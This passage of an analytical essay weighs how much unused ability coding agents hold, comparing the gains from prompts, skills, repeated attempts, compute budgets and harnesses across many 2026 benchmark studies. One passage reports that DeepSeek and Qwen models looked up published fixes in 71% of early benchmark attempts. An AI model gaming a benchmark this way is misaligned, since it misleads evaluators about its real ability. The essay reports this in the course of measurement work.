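Greenblatt and colleagues define a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't itself supply the ability. When testing whether a model knows French, for example, it is reasonable to ask it to translate like a professional, but not to give it a French–English dictionary.

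This suggests that measurements of coding agents should count only help that somebody could have written without knowing the answer. The surest way to ensure this is to settle the wording of the help before anyone has solved the tasks, or to use the same wording on tasks its author has never seen. Li and colleagues took a similar approach by having contributors write skills independently of the benchmark and automatically rejecting any that contained file names, numbers or outputs specific to a task.

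| Help given to the agent | Change in score (percentage points) | Could its author have written it without knowing the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Brief prompt on tools and edge cases | +0.6 | Yes |
| Messages used by Wang and Zhang | +5.1 and +7.1 | Yes |
| Developers' instruction files, Gloaguen and colleagues | +2.4, within chance | Yes |
| Desired behaviour of a bug fix, Kim and colleagues | +8.0 | Yes, knowing only the goal |
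| Public skills, Han and colleagues | +0.3 | Partly, since the tasks came from the skills |
| Expert skills on software tasks, Li and colleagues | +11.6 | Mostly, though some skills describe the output the tests expect |

Describing the desired behaviour doesn't give an agent part of the answer, because a user can know what a program should do without knowing how to make it do that. The configuration skill in Han and colleagues' study is a less clear case. They derived the tasks from the skill, so the skill gave away something the checks were looking for when it named the library. The engineer who had to supply Claude Code with the central idea for restoring a user's session clearly gave it part of the answer.

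Carlini's trick of compiling most of Linux with GCC is harder to classify. He didn't know what the bugs were, but he worked out how to find them, which is part of a compiler writer's job, so some of the credit in his own project is his. Now that he has published the method, anyone can include it in the instructions for another compiler without having solved anything, so it passes the test there.

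In a stricter test, Li and colleagues had three agents write all of their own skills before starting each task. The agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills, whereas skills written by experts raised their scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points. That supports the sceptic, since the experts seem to have contributed something that the models didn't produce alone. But the agents sometimes didn't open the skills they had written, and writing them took effort away from the task, so the low scores don't show that the models lacked the knowledge.

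## What more tokens and repeated attempts add

A user can also keep the same instructions and pay for more computing. They can raise the effort level, so that the model reasons for longer before each action, or raise the limits on a run and let the harness summarise the history whenever it outgrows the context window. They can also start several separate runs of the same task and keep one result, or tell the agent that its result is wrong and let it try again.

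Whether more tokens or another attempt will help depends on why the agent failed. If it ran out of tokens, it needs a longer run. If it was unlucky, a second attempt may be enough. If it misread the request, it will probably misread it again, so it needs feedback that the result is wrong.

### The chance that at least one attempt succeeds

Suppose an agent solves a task with probability *p*, and *k* attempts are independent of each other. All of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so

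chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If *p* is 0.2 and *k* is 10, all ten attempts fail with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, and the chance of at least one success is about 0.89.

This is only the chance that at least one of the ten programs is correct. Picking one of them at random still gives a 20% chance of success, the same as a single attempt. A user with a reliable test can find a correct program if there is one, and makes 4.5 attempts on average if they stop at the first program that passes. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) gives as an early example of selection AlphaCode, which generated a very large number of programs, filtered and grouped them by behavior, and submitted only a few.

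The formula also goes wrong when applied to the average success rate across a set of tasks. Suppose an agent solves half of the tasks 40% of the time and the other half never. Its average is 20%, but ten attempts at each task will solve only about 50% of them, not the 89% that the formula gives, and a thousand attempts will do no better. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) calls the tasks that a model never solves blind spots.

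*UpSkill* (2026) gives a rough correction. If the results of any two attempts have a correlation of ρ, then *k* attempts are equivalent to about *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent ones. In the example, ρ is 0.25, so ten attempts are equivalent to about three independent ones, and the original formula then gives the right answer of 50%. With unlimited attempts, however, the correction gives 59%, which is too high.

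An agent's repeated attempts at a task are far from independent, because they share the same model, request and misunderstandings. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Claude Opus 5.5 completed chains of 20 requests in 66.7% of attempts. With eight attempts per chain, it completed 83.9% of the chains at least once. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 53.2% and 63.9%. If the attempts had been independent and the chains equally hard, both models would have completed more than 99% of the chains at least once.

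### Picking the right attempt

Sunkaraneni and colleagues measured how much of the gain from repeated attempts remains when the hidden tests can't be used to choose a solution. They ran GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, eight times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A single run solved 67.0% of the tasks, and at least one of the eight runs solved 79.0%. To choose among the eight, they had a model reject solutions that looked wrong and then compare the rest in pairs. The chosen solution was correct for 76.4% of the tasks, which is 78% of the possible gain over a single run.

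More runs would hardly have helped, since 16 runs raised the share of tasks with a correct solution only from 79.0% to 79.2%. Better selection would not have helped much either, because none of the eight solutions was correct for 89% of the tasks the system still failed.

The selector did much worse with solutions from another model, Qwen3.6-27B, recovering only 24% of the possible gain. When Sunkaraneni and colleagues gave it access to the project's code, it recovered 40%. The solutions were the same both times, so the improvement came entirely from better information for choosing among them.

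Taking a majority vote over repeated judgements can make a weak judge more accurate. If a judge picks the better of two solutions 60% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of 25 votes is right about 85% of the time. But a model repeats some of its mistakes from vote to vote, just as it does from attempt to attempt. The agents in BOBA were right only 53% of the time when judging whether a finished program was correct, and repeating such inaccurate judgements helps little.

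A check is often more useful while the agent is still working than after it has finished. In BOBA, telling the agent once that verification had failed and letting it attempt one repair raised the average share of chains completed from 51% to 59%. However, the repairs also raised the share of chains in which working features broke by 3 to 9 percentage points. *Agentic Reverse Engineering* (2026) compared the two uses of a check on tasks where the agent had to discover an unknown program. A single attempt passed 14.6% of the time, the best of 40 independent attempts passed 40.3% of the time, and an agent that revised its program 40 times in response to feedback passed 63.7% of the time.

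### Larger budgets on software tasks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, ran the broadest study of larger compute budgets. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Two cover software: SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which an agent carries out tasks by typing commands. The others cover mathematics, medicine, expert knowledge and cyberattacks.

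Six models attempted the software tasks, the newest being GPT-5.4 from March 2026. They all used the same simple harness, which summarised the history once it passed 130,000 tokens. Each run could use up to 10 million tokens on Terminal-Bench or 30 million on SWE-bench Pro, and the agent could submit up to 999 answers. The harness reported whether each answer was correct in half of the runs, and confirmed only that the answer was saved in the rest. After each submission, the harness prompted the agent to refine the answer or try something different. A run ended early if the agent kept submitting the same answer.

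The extra tokens added little on the coding benchmarks. Raising the limit from 16 million tokens to 30 million improved the SWE-bench Pro score by 0.3 percentage points, averaged over the models. Raising it from 7.3 million to 10 million improved the Terminal-Bench score by 1.3 points. But raising it from one million to 10 million added 11.7 points on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, though McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 problems from it.

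The software gains are small partly because McFadyen and colleagues measured them from the most generous limits in published tests. Some tests of SWE-bench Pro stop an agent after 50 turns, which is about 473,000 tokens, and the median time limit on Terminal-Bench is 15 minutes. A user with limits that tight could gain much more by raising them. On Terminal-Bench, all six models were also still improving at 10 million tokens. The 1.3-point gain there came from only 1.4 times as many tokens. If every further 1.4-fold increase added as much, a tenfold increase would add about nine points.

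Repeated submissions helped far more than tokens alone. Between the first submission and the last useful one, scores rose by 14.4 points on SWE-bench Pro and 10.4 on Terminal-Bench. Agents told whether they were right gained 16.0 and 12.4 points, and those given no feedback still gained 12.7 and 8.4. On SWE-bench Pro, 90% of the gain came within three or four submissions. On Terminal-Bench, reaching 90% took five submissions with feedback and 14 without.

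McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even if the agent later replaced that answer with a wrong one. This overstates the success of runs without feedback, because a user would normally keep the last version. It seems to matter little on SWE-bench Pro, where agents that found a correct answer kept it. The 12.7-point gain there is therefore good evidence of an elicitation gap, since agents could often improve on their first answer when given a standard prompt to reconsider. Wang and Zhang gained only one task in 113 by asking an agent to review its plan, so it may matter that McFadyen's agents were reconsidering finished code.

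A larger budget did so little partly because few runs used up their tokens. When agents on SWE-bench Pro received feedback, 68.7% of the runs ended with a correct answer, 31.0% ended with the agent repeating itself, and 0.3% ran out of tokens. On Terminal-Bench, 13.2% of runs ran out of tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten short ones that used the same total number of tokens, counting a task as solved if any of the ten runs solved it. On SWE-bench Pro, one run of 30 million tokens solved 67.3% of the tasks, and ten runs of 3 million solved 70.1%. On Terminal-Bench, splitting a total of 10 million tokens into ten runs raised the share solved from 65.7% to 72.0%. With much smaller totals, the single long run did better because a tenth of the tokens was too few to finish a task. Newer models generally gained less from the split, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on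 Terminal-Bench with ten short runs than with one long one.

### What perfect selection would achieve

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, estimated the best results anyone could get from 21 models on 16 benchmarks, nine of which test programming in single attempts and two of which use agents. Using a perfect guide to send each task to the model most likely to solve it would remove, on average, 54% of the errors made by the best single model on each benchmark. Running every model ten times on every task, and using a perfect judge to pick out a correct answer whenever there was one, would remove 82%.

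The paper's subtitle, "Benchmarks Miss 82% of Model Performance", is misleading. If a model scores 90%, removing 82% of its errors raises the score to 98.2%, a gain of only 8.2 points. Across the 16 benchmarks, the average score rose from 82.4% to 95.2%. The rise was much larger on Terminal-Bench, from 40.8% to 74.2%.

These figures are a ceiling because they depend on a judge that has the right answer, never makes a mistake and costs nothing. No user has such a judge for ordinary programming. The gain also comes partly from using 21 models, whereas an overhang is the unused ability of a single model. Fowler and colleagues describe the 82% as a comparison at equal cost, but in their own figures the average cost per task rises from 17 cents to $9.34.

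Answers to some well-specified tasks, such as factoring an RSA number or writing a formal proof, can be checked almost perfectly. On these tasks, a user can reach the limit of what their current models can do by paying for enough attempts.

Even a ceiling is easy to overestimate. Suppose two models each solve a task half of the time. In ten runs each, one may happen to succeed six times and the other four. Choosing the better record suggests a success rate of 60%, although the true rate for both models is 50%. Fowler and colleagues corrected for this when they estimated the value of choosing the right model. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the correction lowered the estimate from 53.6% to 49.1%.

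### The dispute over how much is left

Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical of longer runs in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*. They gave agents search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks, and whenever an agent tried to finish, they told it to keep working until it had filled a set amount of context. As that amount grew, accuracy usually rose at first, then levelled off or fell, though some agents got worse from the start. Individual tasks switched back and forth between solved and unsolved.

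Differences in scoring partly explain why this result seems to conflict with that of McFadyen and colleagues, whose curves never fall. In their study, an agent's score could not fall after it had submitted a correct answer. The agents in the sceptical study had to keep working and could spoil a correct answer. In the main experiment they also kept their full history, whereas McFadyen and colleagues' harness summarised it. A longer run gives an agent more chances to find the correct answer, but the agent will reliably keep that answer only if it can tell that it is correct.

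Findings on parallel attempts show a similar disagreement. Li, Ming and colleagues found that agents fell well short of the ceiling when they had to choose among their own attempts, whereas a selector built by Sunkaraneni and colleagues recovered 78% of the possible gain on one set of solutions. The selector recovered far less on another set, so neither result reliably predicts the gain for a new combination of model and task.

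The same question came up in a 2025 online debate about overhangs. One contributor guessed that spending as much on computing as on human wages, or far more, might advance ability by six to 12 months, but that the expense would make this somewhat impractical. The contributor noted that GPT-5 at high effort was already fairly expensive and that the known returns to further spending were not impressive. Another participant objected that the price of the current setup is little guide to how much headroom remains. A third refused to count gains from enormous spending as unused ability at all, because such spending is so inefficient.

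The guess is hard to apply to current models. If time horizons double every seven months, 6 to 12 months of progress makes them 1.8 to 3.3 times as long. If they double every 3.6 months, the same period makes them 3 to 10 times as long. Nothing suggests that the value of extra computing has grown to match.

Later measurements suggest that the gain from more tokens and attempts depends on the task. On repairs to existing projects, a few attempts capture nearly all of the gain, and most of the remaining failures are on problems the model keeps failing however often it tries. On long jobs with good tests, such as rebuilding the larger MirrorCode programs, bigger token budgets seem to keep helping.

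### When a gain is bought

A gain counts towards the overhang only if it fits within the budget *B*, the most that anyone is prepared to spend. Suppose the default setup solves 40% of tasks at $2 per task, while a better setup solves 46% at the same cost and 55% at $20 per task. The first six percentage points are unused ability because they require no extra spending. The other nine cost an extra $18 per task, or $200 for each additional task solved, so they count only if solving a task is worth that much.

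The price of each additional success rises quickly, because the easy tasks need only one or two attempts and most of the later ones go to tasks the model cannot do. The figures that Fowler and colleagues give for Terminal-Bench show how steep the rise can be:

| Runs on each task | Tasks solved with a perfect judge | Cost per task | Cost of each additional task solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, once | 40.8% | $2.61 | |
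| All the models, once each | 57.4% | $12.29 | $58 |
| All the models, ten times each | 74.2% | $122.89 | $658 |

Stopping at the first correct answer would reduce these costs, but they don't include the cost of judging the answers.

One way to set *B* is to use what a person would charge for the same work. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, $658 is a bad price for a 15-minute repair but a good one for a two-day job. By this standard, the $251 gotree run was very cheap.

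A user can also compare the price with a stronger model's. The system that Sunkaraneni and colleagues built around GPT-5.4 nano solved 76.2% of the tasks for $1.10 each when it used three votes on each pair of solutions. Claude Opus 4.5 reportedly solved 76.4% for $1.05 each, though under different conditions. A user who can buy the stronger model loses nothing by leaving the small model's extra ability unused.

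For a safety test, the relevant budget is an attacker's, because a government or a criminal group may be able to afford gains that are much too expensive for ordinary programming. In a study by McFadyen and colleagues, all ten models that attempted a set of 71 small hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens per run.

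## What the surrounding software adds

In controlled comparisons from 2026, swapping one well-made harness for another usually changes the pass rate by less than five percentage points. But some combinations of model and harness do much worse than others, and a swap can also multiply the cost. These results give only limited support to many developers' belief that a better harness brings out far more of a model's ability. Switching harness would be a convenient way to close an overhang, because it requires no new model, better request or test suite.

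### What differs between harnesses

All coding harnesses run the same basic loop, but they differ in the tools they offer, the instructions they add to the prompt, what they do when the history grows too long, and when they end a run. Some also let the model hand part of a job to a subagent. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared three popular harnesses that differ in most of these ways:

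| | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | A command line | A command line and tools to read, write and edit files | The same, plus tools to search files and fetch web pages |
| Instructions and tool descriptions sent with every model call | About 800 tokens | About 16,600 tokens | About 7,000 tokens |
| When the history grows too long | The run ends | Condenses the history | Drops old tool results and condenses the history |
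| Subagents | No | Yes | Yes |

A model with only a command line can read, search and change files by typing ordinary commands, so the lack of other tools limits it less than it might seem. A separate editing tool mainly makes the work tidier, for example by replacing one passage in a file without the model having to write a command that might damage the rest.

A subagent is a separate run of the model that starts with an empty history. The main agent might start one to find every place where a program uses a certain function. The subagent may read 30 files, but it returns only a short list, so the files take up no space in the main agent's context window. The drawback is that the main agent doesn't receive anything the subagent leaves out.

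Stopping rules and similar details are easy to overlook, but they account for several of the largest gaps that researchers have measured. When a reply reaches the maximum length, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode does not. Some harnesses end a run if the agent keeps repeating a failed action, or interrupt a command that takes too long.

*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the parts separately by adding them to mini-SWE-agent and running it on ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program without seeing any tests. File tools and subagents designed for this kind of task helped most consistently. Condensing the history or adding general-purpose subagents sometimes lowered the score. All the parts together added 7.4 points for one model and 6.2 for another. One of the specialised subagents compared the new program's output with the original's, which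 supplied some of the feedback that ProgramBench leaves out. Part of the gain therefore came from better checking, which a user could also have requested in the instructions.

### The case for large gains

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, argues that the harness, along with the model's reasoning, increasingly limits what agents achieve. It traces the idea to SWE-agent, whose developers substantially raised a model's scores on SWE-bench by redesigning the commands it could use, without changing the model itself.

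The best-known figures from that period are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites work by Pimpale and colleagues in which the model scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot, a gap of 29 points. By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 passes 93% to 95% of the benchmark's tasks, excluding the hardest, in each of Liu and Han's three harnesses, so a better harness could add at most about seven points on those tasks.

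Newer benchmarks leave more room for improvement. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) lists nine entries for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench's public leaderboard, with scores from 58.0% in Claude Code to 79.8% in a harness called ForgeCode. It compares this range to the difference between model generations. However, a different organisation built each harness, and any of them may have tuned theirs to the benchmark.

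Liu and Han note that two research groups also reported spreads of 23.8 and 27.4 points between harnesses in early versions of the groups' 2026 benchmarks. Both groups later revised their studies, and the revisions help explain why the first figures were so large.

### A swap compared with a rerun

A model's score varies somewhat between runs even in the same harness. Liu and Han therefore compared each harness swap with a rerun of the same model on the same tasks in the same harness. They ran seven models in all three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified. All seven attempted its 45 hardest tasks, and four also attempted 447 others. The agents had no internet access because in early runs DeepSeek and Qwen models had looked up the published fix in 71% of their attempts.

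No harness led consistently. On the 45 hard tasks, each of the three harnesses came first with two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied for first with the seventh. On the larger set, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than five points in eight of 12 comparisons. The other four all involved OpenCode with one of two Qwen models. Claude Code beat mini-SWE-agent by an average of 0.2 points across four models, with a 90% interval from 0.9 points behind to 1.2 ahead, although Claude Code sends about 20 times as much introductory text with every call.

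Two runs can have the same score but solve different tasks. For example, if two runs each solve 20 tasks but have only 17 of them in common, six outcomes differ. On the hard tasks, a rerun typically changed 13% of the outcomes, or about six of 45. Swapping the harness also changed 13%, while swapping the model changed 26%.

If a harness brought out a special ability, it should keep solving the same tasks that another harness fails. Liu and Han checked this with the two Qwen models. They found 12 cases where only one of two harnesses solved a task in the first run and only one solved it in the rerun. The same harness succeeded both times in five cases, and the other harness succeeded in the rerun in seven, which is what one would expect from luck.

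Years of work on the surrounding software may also add little to what a strong model can do. Claude Opus 5 solved 35 or 36 of the 45 hard tasks in the current Claude Code. Its score stayed within one task of that range when Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools, removed the command line, or used a year-old release of Claude Code. Forty-five tasks are too few to detect a modest gain, but they would probably have been enough to detect one as large as the 2024 gain.

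### The exceptions

In this study's clearest harness effect, Qwen3.8-27B solved 70% of the larger task set in OpenCode, eight to nine percentage points less than in the other two harnesses. The likely cause is the limit on reply length. OpenCode ended 34 attempts after a reply reached the limit, and 33 of them failed. Claude Code also cut off replies in 52 attempts, but it then prompted the model to continue. When Liu and Han raised OpenCode's limit and reran the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. The increase supports this explanation but could still be due to chance.

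With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode did best, solving 27 of the 45 hard tasks in each of two runs. mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20, which gave OpenCode an average lead of 14 percentage points. The cause is unclear. On the larger task set, the same model's scores in these two harnesses were less than two points apart. The 14-point lead was also the largest of 21 comparisons on the hard tasks, so luck probably inflated it.

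### Longer tasks and other models

In February 2026, METR tested whether two commercial harnesses would lengthen the time horizons it had measured with its own harnesses. For Claude Opus 4.5, it compared Claude Code with ReAct, a plain loop that takes one action at a time. For GPT-5, it compared Codex with Triframe. Before each step in Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out the highest-rated action.

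Claude Code beat the plain loop in 50.7% of METR's random samples of the data, which is close to chance. Codex beat METR's own harness, Triframe, in only 14.5%, so Triframe may have been better for GPT-5, although the difference was not statistically significant. METR also raised Claude Code's token limit from eight million to 32 million in case it needed more, but this barely changed the time horizon.

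These results do not rule out some harness effect. METR did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that might work much better with Codex, though it doubted that this pairing would more than double the time horizon. A doubling would still equal about four to seven months of progress at the rates METR and others have estimated.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, using 642 repaired tasks from SWE-bench Pro. They ran three models (GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling) in mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi, another open-source harness. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success and failure, differences between models explained 2.7%, and differences between harnesses explained 0.3%. Nearly all of the rest was variation between individual attempts.

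The harness's 0.3% share of the variance makes its effect sound smaller than it was. The harness typically changed the success rate by about 1.3 percentage points, compared with roughly four for the model. To get the harness figure, start with the fraction of attempts that succeeded, *p*, which was about 0.94. The variance of the outcomes is *p*(1 − *p*), or about 0.057, and 0.3% of that is 0.00017, whose square root is 0.013. The model's share of the variance is also small, because all three models did well on most of the tasks.

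Inkling, the weakest of the three, was again an exception. It solved 84.1% of the tasks in Pi, 89.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 91.6% in OpenCode. On a subset of 51 hard tasks, it solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode, a gap of more than 20 percentage points. An average over many models and easy tasks can therefore hide a loss that matters to someone using one model for difficult work.

### Where the large gaps come from

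The large and small estimates can both be right, because they often measure different things. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Claw-SWE-Bench*. They first connected a general-purpose harness called OpenClaw to their benchmark with a simple adapter that required the model to write out its changes in an exact format. The model solved 19.3% of the tasks, and the benchmark could not apply its changes for 69% of them. When the model could edit the files directly and the benchmark collected the changes, it solved 71.2%. Most of that 52-point difference reflects the poor adapter, not a difference between products people use.

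Zheng and colleagues then compared seven properly connected harnesses, running each three times with each of three models. The gap between the best and worst harness was 24.3 points for Qwen 3.6-flash, the weakest model, and about ten for each of the other two. GenericAgent, a harness designed to save tokens, came last every time. Excluding it and a modified version of it shrinks the gaps to 10.3 points for Qwen and to 4.4 and 5.6 for the others. These gaps depend heavily on the worst harness in the study, but overhang is measured from the harness a user already has.

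Single runs can also exaggerate the differences between harnesses. Liu and Han cite a study in which scores from ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to six points. If seven equally good harnesses are each run once, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest score will typically be about four points above the lowest by chance.

Weaker models seem to depend more on the harness. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, ran ten models in seven harnesses on realistic office and software tasks, once each. The gap between the best and worst harness was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models and 39.2 points for Qwen3.8-27B. In Goose, one of its worst harnesses, Qwen3.8-27B repeatedly tried to call a file-reading tool that Goose does not have, while other models read the files through the command line. On the SWE-bench Verified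 leaderboard, Hu and colleagues found that OpenHands, a more elaborate harness than mini-SWE-agent, outscored it by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 with a stronger model.

This pattern has exceptions. In Hu and colleagues' tests, stronger models sometimes gained more than weaker ones on open-ended tasks, perhaps because only the stronger models could use the extra features well. Starace predicted that better models would depend less on the harness when answering research questions that required tools, but his results contradicted this. One gap between harnesses reached 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7, after he excluded attempts that a software fault spoiled. However, the plain loop in his study had a different web tool from the other two harnesses, which may explain some of the difference.

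The strongest evidence for large gaps in current models comes from Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*. They ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on 63 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 4:

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% |
| The vendor's own (Claude Code or Codex) | 49.2% | 55.6% |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% |
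| Pi | 30.2% | 60.3% |

Claude solved 36 tasks in OpenHands and 19 in Pi, a difference too large to be explained by chance. For GPT-6 Astra, Pi was the best harness. The models may differ partly because Pi sets no time limit on commands by default, so an agent whose command never finishes can use up all its time without learning that anything is wrong. GPT-6 Astra largely avoided this problem by setting its own time limits on most of its commands in Pi.

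These results suggest a much smaller overhang for people who already use the vendor's harness. The best alternative harness solved five more tasks than Claude Code when both ran Claude Opus 5, and three more than Codex when both ran GPT-6 Astra. Even these small gains may be too high, because Li, Zhou and colleagues scored only one run per task, and the best score among several harnesses is partly luck. For someone using Claude Opus 5 in Pi, the elicitation gap on these tasks is about 27 points.

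Training can also make a model dependent on one harness. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records of agents working in one harness lost up to 29 points in another. But a vendor's own harness is not always the best for its models. Zhipu AI advertises that its GLM model scores 2.4 points higher in its own harness, ZCode, than in Claude Code. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a GLM model scored 6.8 points lower in ZCode than in Inspect, a general testing harness, while a DeepSeek model scored 4.4 points higher in DeepSeek's own harness than in Inspect.

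A harness matters more when the model's context window is small. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model's window to 20,480 tokens, barely more than Claude Code's introductory text. A harness that shortened old tool results and responded when the agent got stuck raised the number of tasks solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. Many current models have windows of a million tokens, so they need this help much less on ordinary repairs.

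### What a harness does to the cost

Harnesses can differ much more in token use than in pass rate. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands on 50 terminal tasks. For each model, pass rates differed by at most eight percentage points across the harnesses. But with Qwen 3.6 Plus, OpenCode used 1.15 million tokens per solved task, about 40 times as many as Goose, which used 28,000.

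The 40-fold figure is probably much too high. Goose solved 48% of the tasks with this model, so 28,000 tokens per solved task is about 13,500 per attempt. An attempt took 18 turns on average, or about 750 tokens per turn. A harness normally resends its instructions and the growing history on every turn, so the true count per turn should be far larger. Vats and Golev included this repeated text in OpenCode's count but relied on a single total from Goose. They acknowledge the different accounting but consider the result robust. On other tasks, Yao and colleagues found that OpenCode used only 1.3 times as many tokens as Goose.

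Liu and Han give a more credible range, based on the vendors' prices. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive of their three harnesses cost 8% more per attempt than the cheapest. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive cost three to four times as much as the cheapest. Each task solved with that model cost 4.28 yuan (about 60 US cents) in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. Claude Code's pass rate was slightly higher, but the difference could have been due to chance.

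An agent with shorter instructions can still use more tokens in total. Over 100 model calls, Claude Code sends about 1.7 million tokens of introductory text and mini-SWE-agent sends about 80,000. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps on average and Claude Code took 104. The longer runs cancelled out the saving, and mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three agents.

A cheaper harness can also reduce the overhang indirectly. At GLM-5.3-Flash's prices, a user could make at least three attempts in OpenCode for the price of one in Claude Code. If a reliable test can identify a correct solution, the extra attempts may raise the pass rate more than any difference between the two harnesses. Sometimes the cheaper harness also solves more tasks. Li, Zhou and colleagues found that on Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra solved 60.3% of the tasks in Pi at $4.66 each and 52.4% in DeepSeek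 Harness at $19.94.

### Interactive work and teams of agents

These comparisons all use self-contained tasks that an agent attempts without a user. METR notes that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and often check the agent's work as it goes. A harness that shows the agent's changes clearly, asks for permission at the right moment or makes mistakes easy to undo could save users a lot of time without raising any benchmark score. GPT-5's offers of further help in METR's unattended runs may reflect this mismatch between interactive use and unattended testing.

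Gorinova and colleagues make a related objection about large projects. They distinguish the harness around a single agent from an outer layer of software that divides a goal into tasks, assigns them to many agents and sends the results for review. In their system, one agent splits a requested feature into smaller jobs, others write the code, and further agents review and test it. Benchmarks usually test only the inner harness, so a small difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent is little evidence of how much the outer layer could add. The leaderboard scores that Gorinova and colleagues cite also test only the inner harness, so they don't show that the outer layer adds much either.

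Long projects do not necessarily need elaborate software. The gotree rebuild and Carlini's C compiler both relied on simple harnesses.

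## How much work people hand over to agents

The delegation gap consists of tasks that people don't give to an agent, which no harness can help with. It is hard to measure because agents' usage logs don't record work people do by hand. Anthropic and OpenAI see only the work they receive, so they search it for signs that people are using agents for less than they could, such as short runs or light use of a model's reasoning.

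### How long agents work before they stop

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on logs from Claude Code. Its main measure is the length of a turn, which begins when the agent starts working and ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and this hardly changed over several months. Between October 2025 and January 2026, however, the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

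These figures cover only interactive sessions. They exclude agents that run with no user present, such as the ones Carlini ran in an endless loop, and so omit some of the work that people delegate most completely.

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can approve all actions in advance. People with fewer than 50 sessions do this about 20% of the time, and people with 750 do it over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they stop checking every step and watch for trouble instead. But people who dislike the agent presumably stop using it, so the trend doesn't prove that individuals trust it more over time. The data include only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day.

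Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions by cause. The most common causes were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
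| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Users took the work back in only 14% of interruptions, and some of them may already have had what they needed. They interrupted much more often because Claude was missing context. Claude also stopped to offer a choice or clarify the request in 48% of the turns. Fuller requests might have prevented many of these stops and interruptions, so they are more a problem of elicitation than of delegation.

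### The argument from smooth growth

Anthropic infers a "significant deployment overhang" partly from the growth of the longest turns. The argument has five steps:

1. The longest turns nearly doubled in length between October and January.
2. They grew smoothly, without jumps when Anthropic released new models.
3. If better models were the only cause, each release would have produced a jump.
4. Something else must therefore have contributed, such as growing trust among heavy users, more ambitious tasks or improvements to Claude Code.
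5. So existing models could already work for longer than people let them.

The third step assumes that people respond to a new model at once. They may switch over several weeks and try longer tasks only after shorter ones succeed. Anthropic also plots a seven-day average, which would blur a small jump. A better model could therefore produce smooth growth by itself. The delay would still be a delegation gap, but it would last weeks rather than reflect a large reserve of ability built up over a year.

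Later data from outside Anthropic look less smooth. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, from a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams, found that the 99.9th percentile turn length held at around 70 to 100 minutes with Claude Opus 4.6. With Opus 4.7, it rose above 150 minutes during early adoption, then settled near 90. A release can evidently affect the longest turns, but because they soon returned to the old range, the peak may only reflect people trying out the new model.

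The move from the fourth step to the fifth is weaker still, because it depends on why runs got longer. If users simply came to trust the agent more, they could have delegated more in October, so there was a delegation gap. But if improvements to Claude Code made longer runs possible, the October version may not have been able to handle them, even if users had trusted it more.

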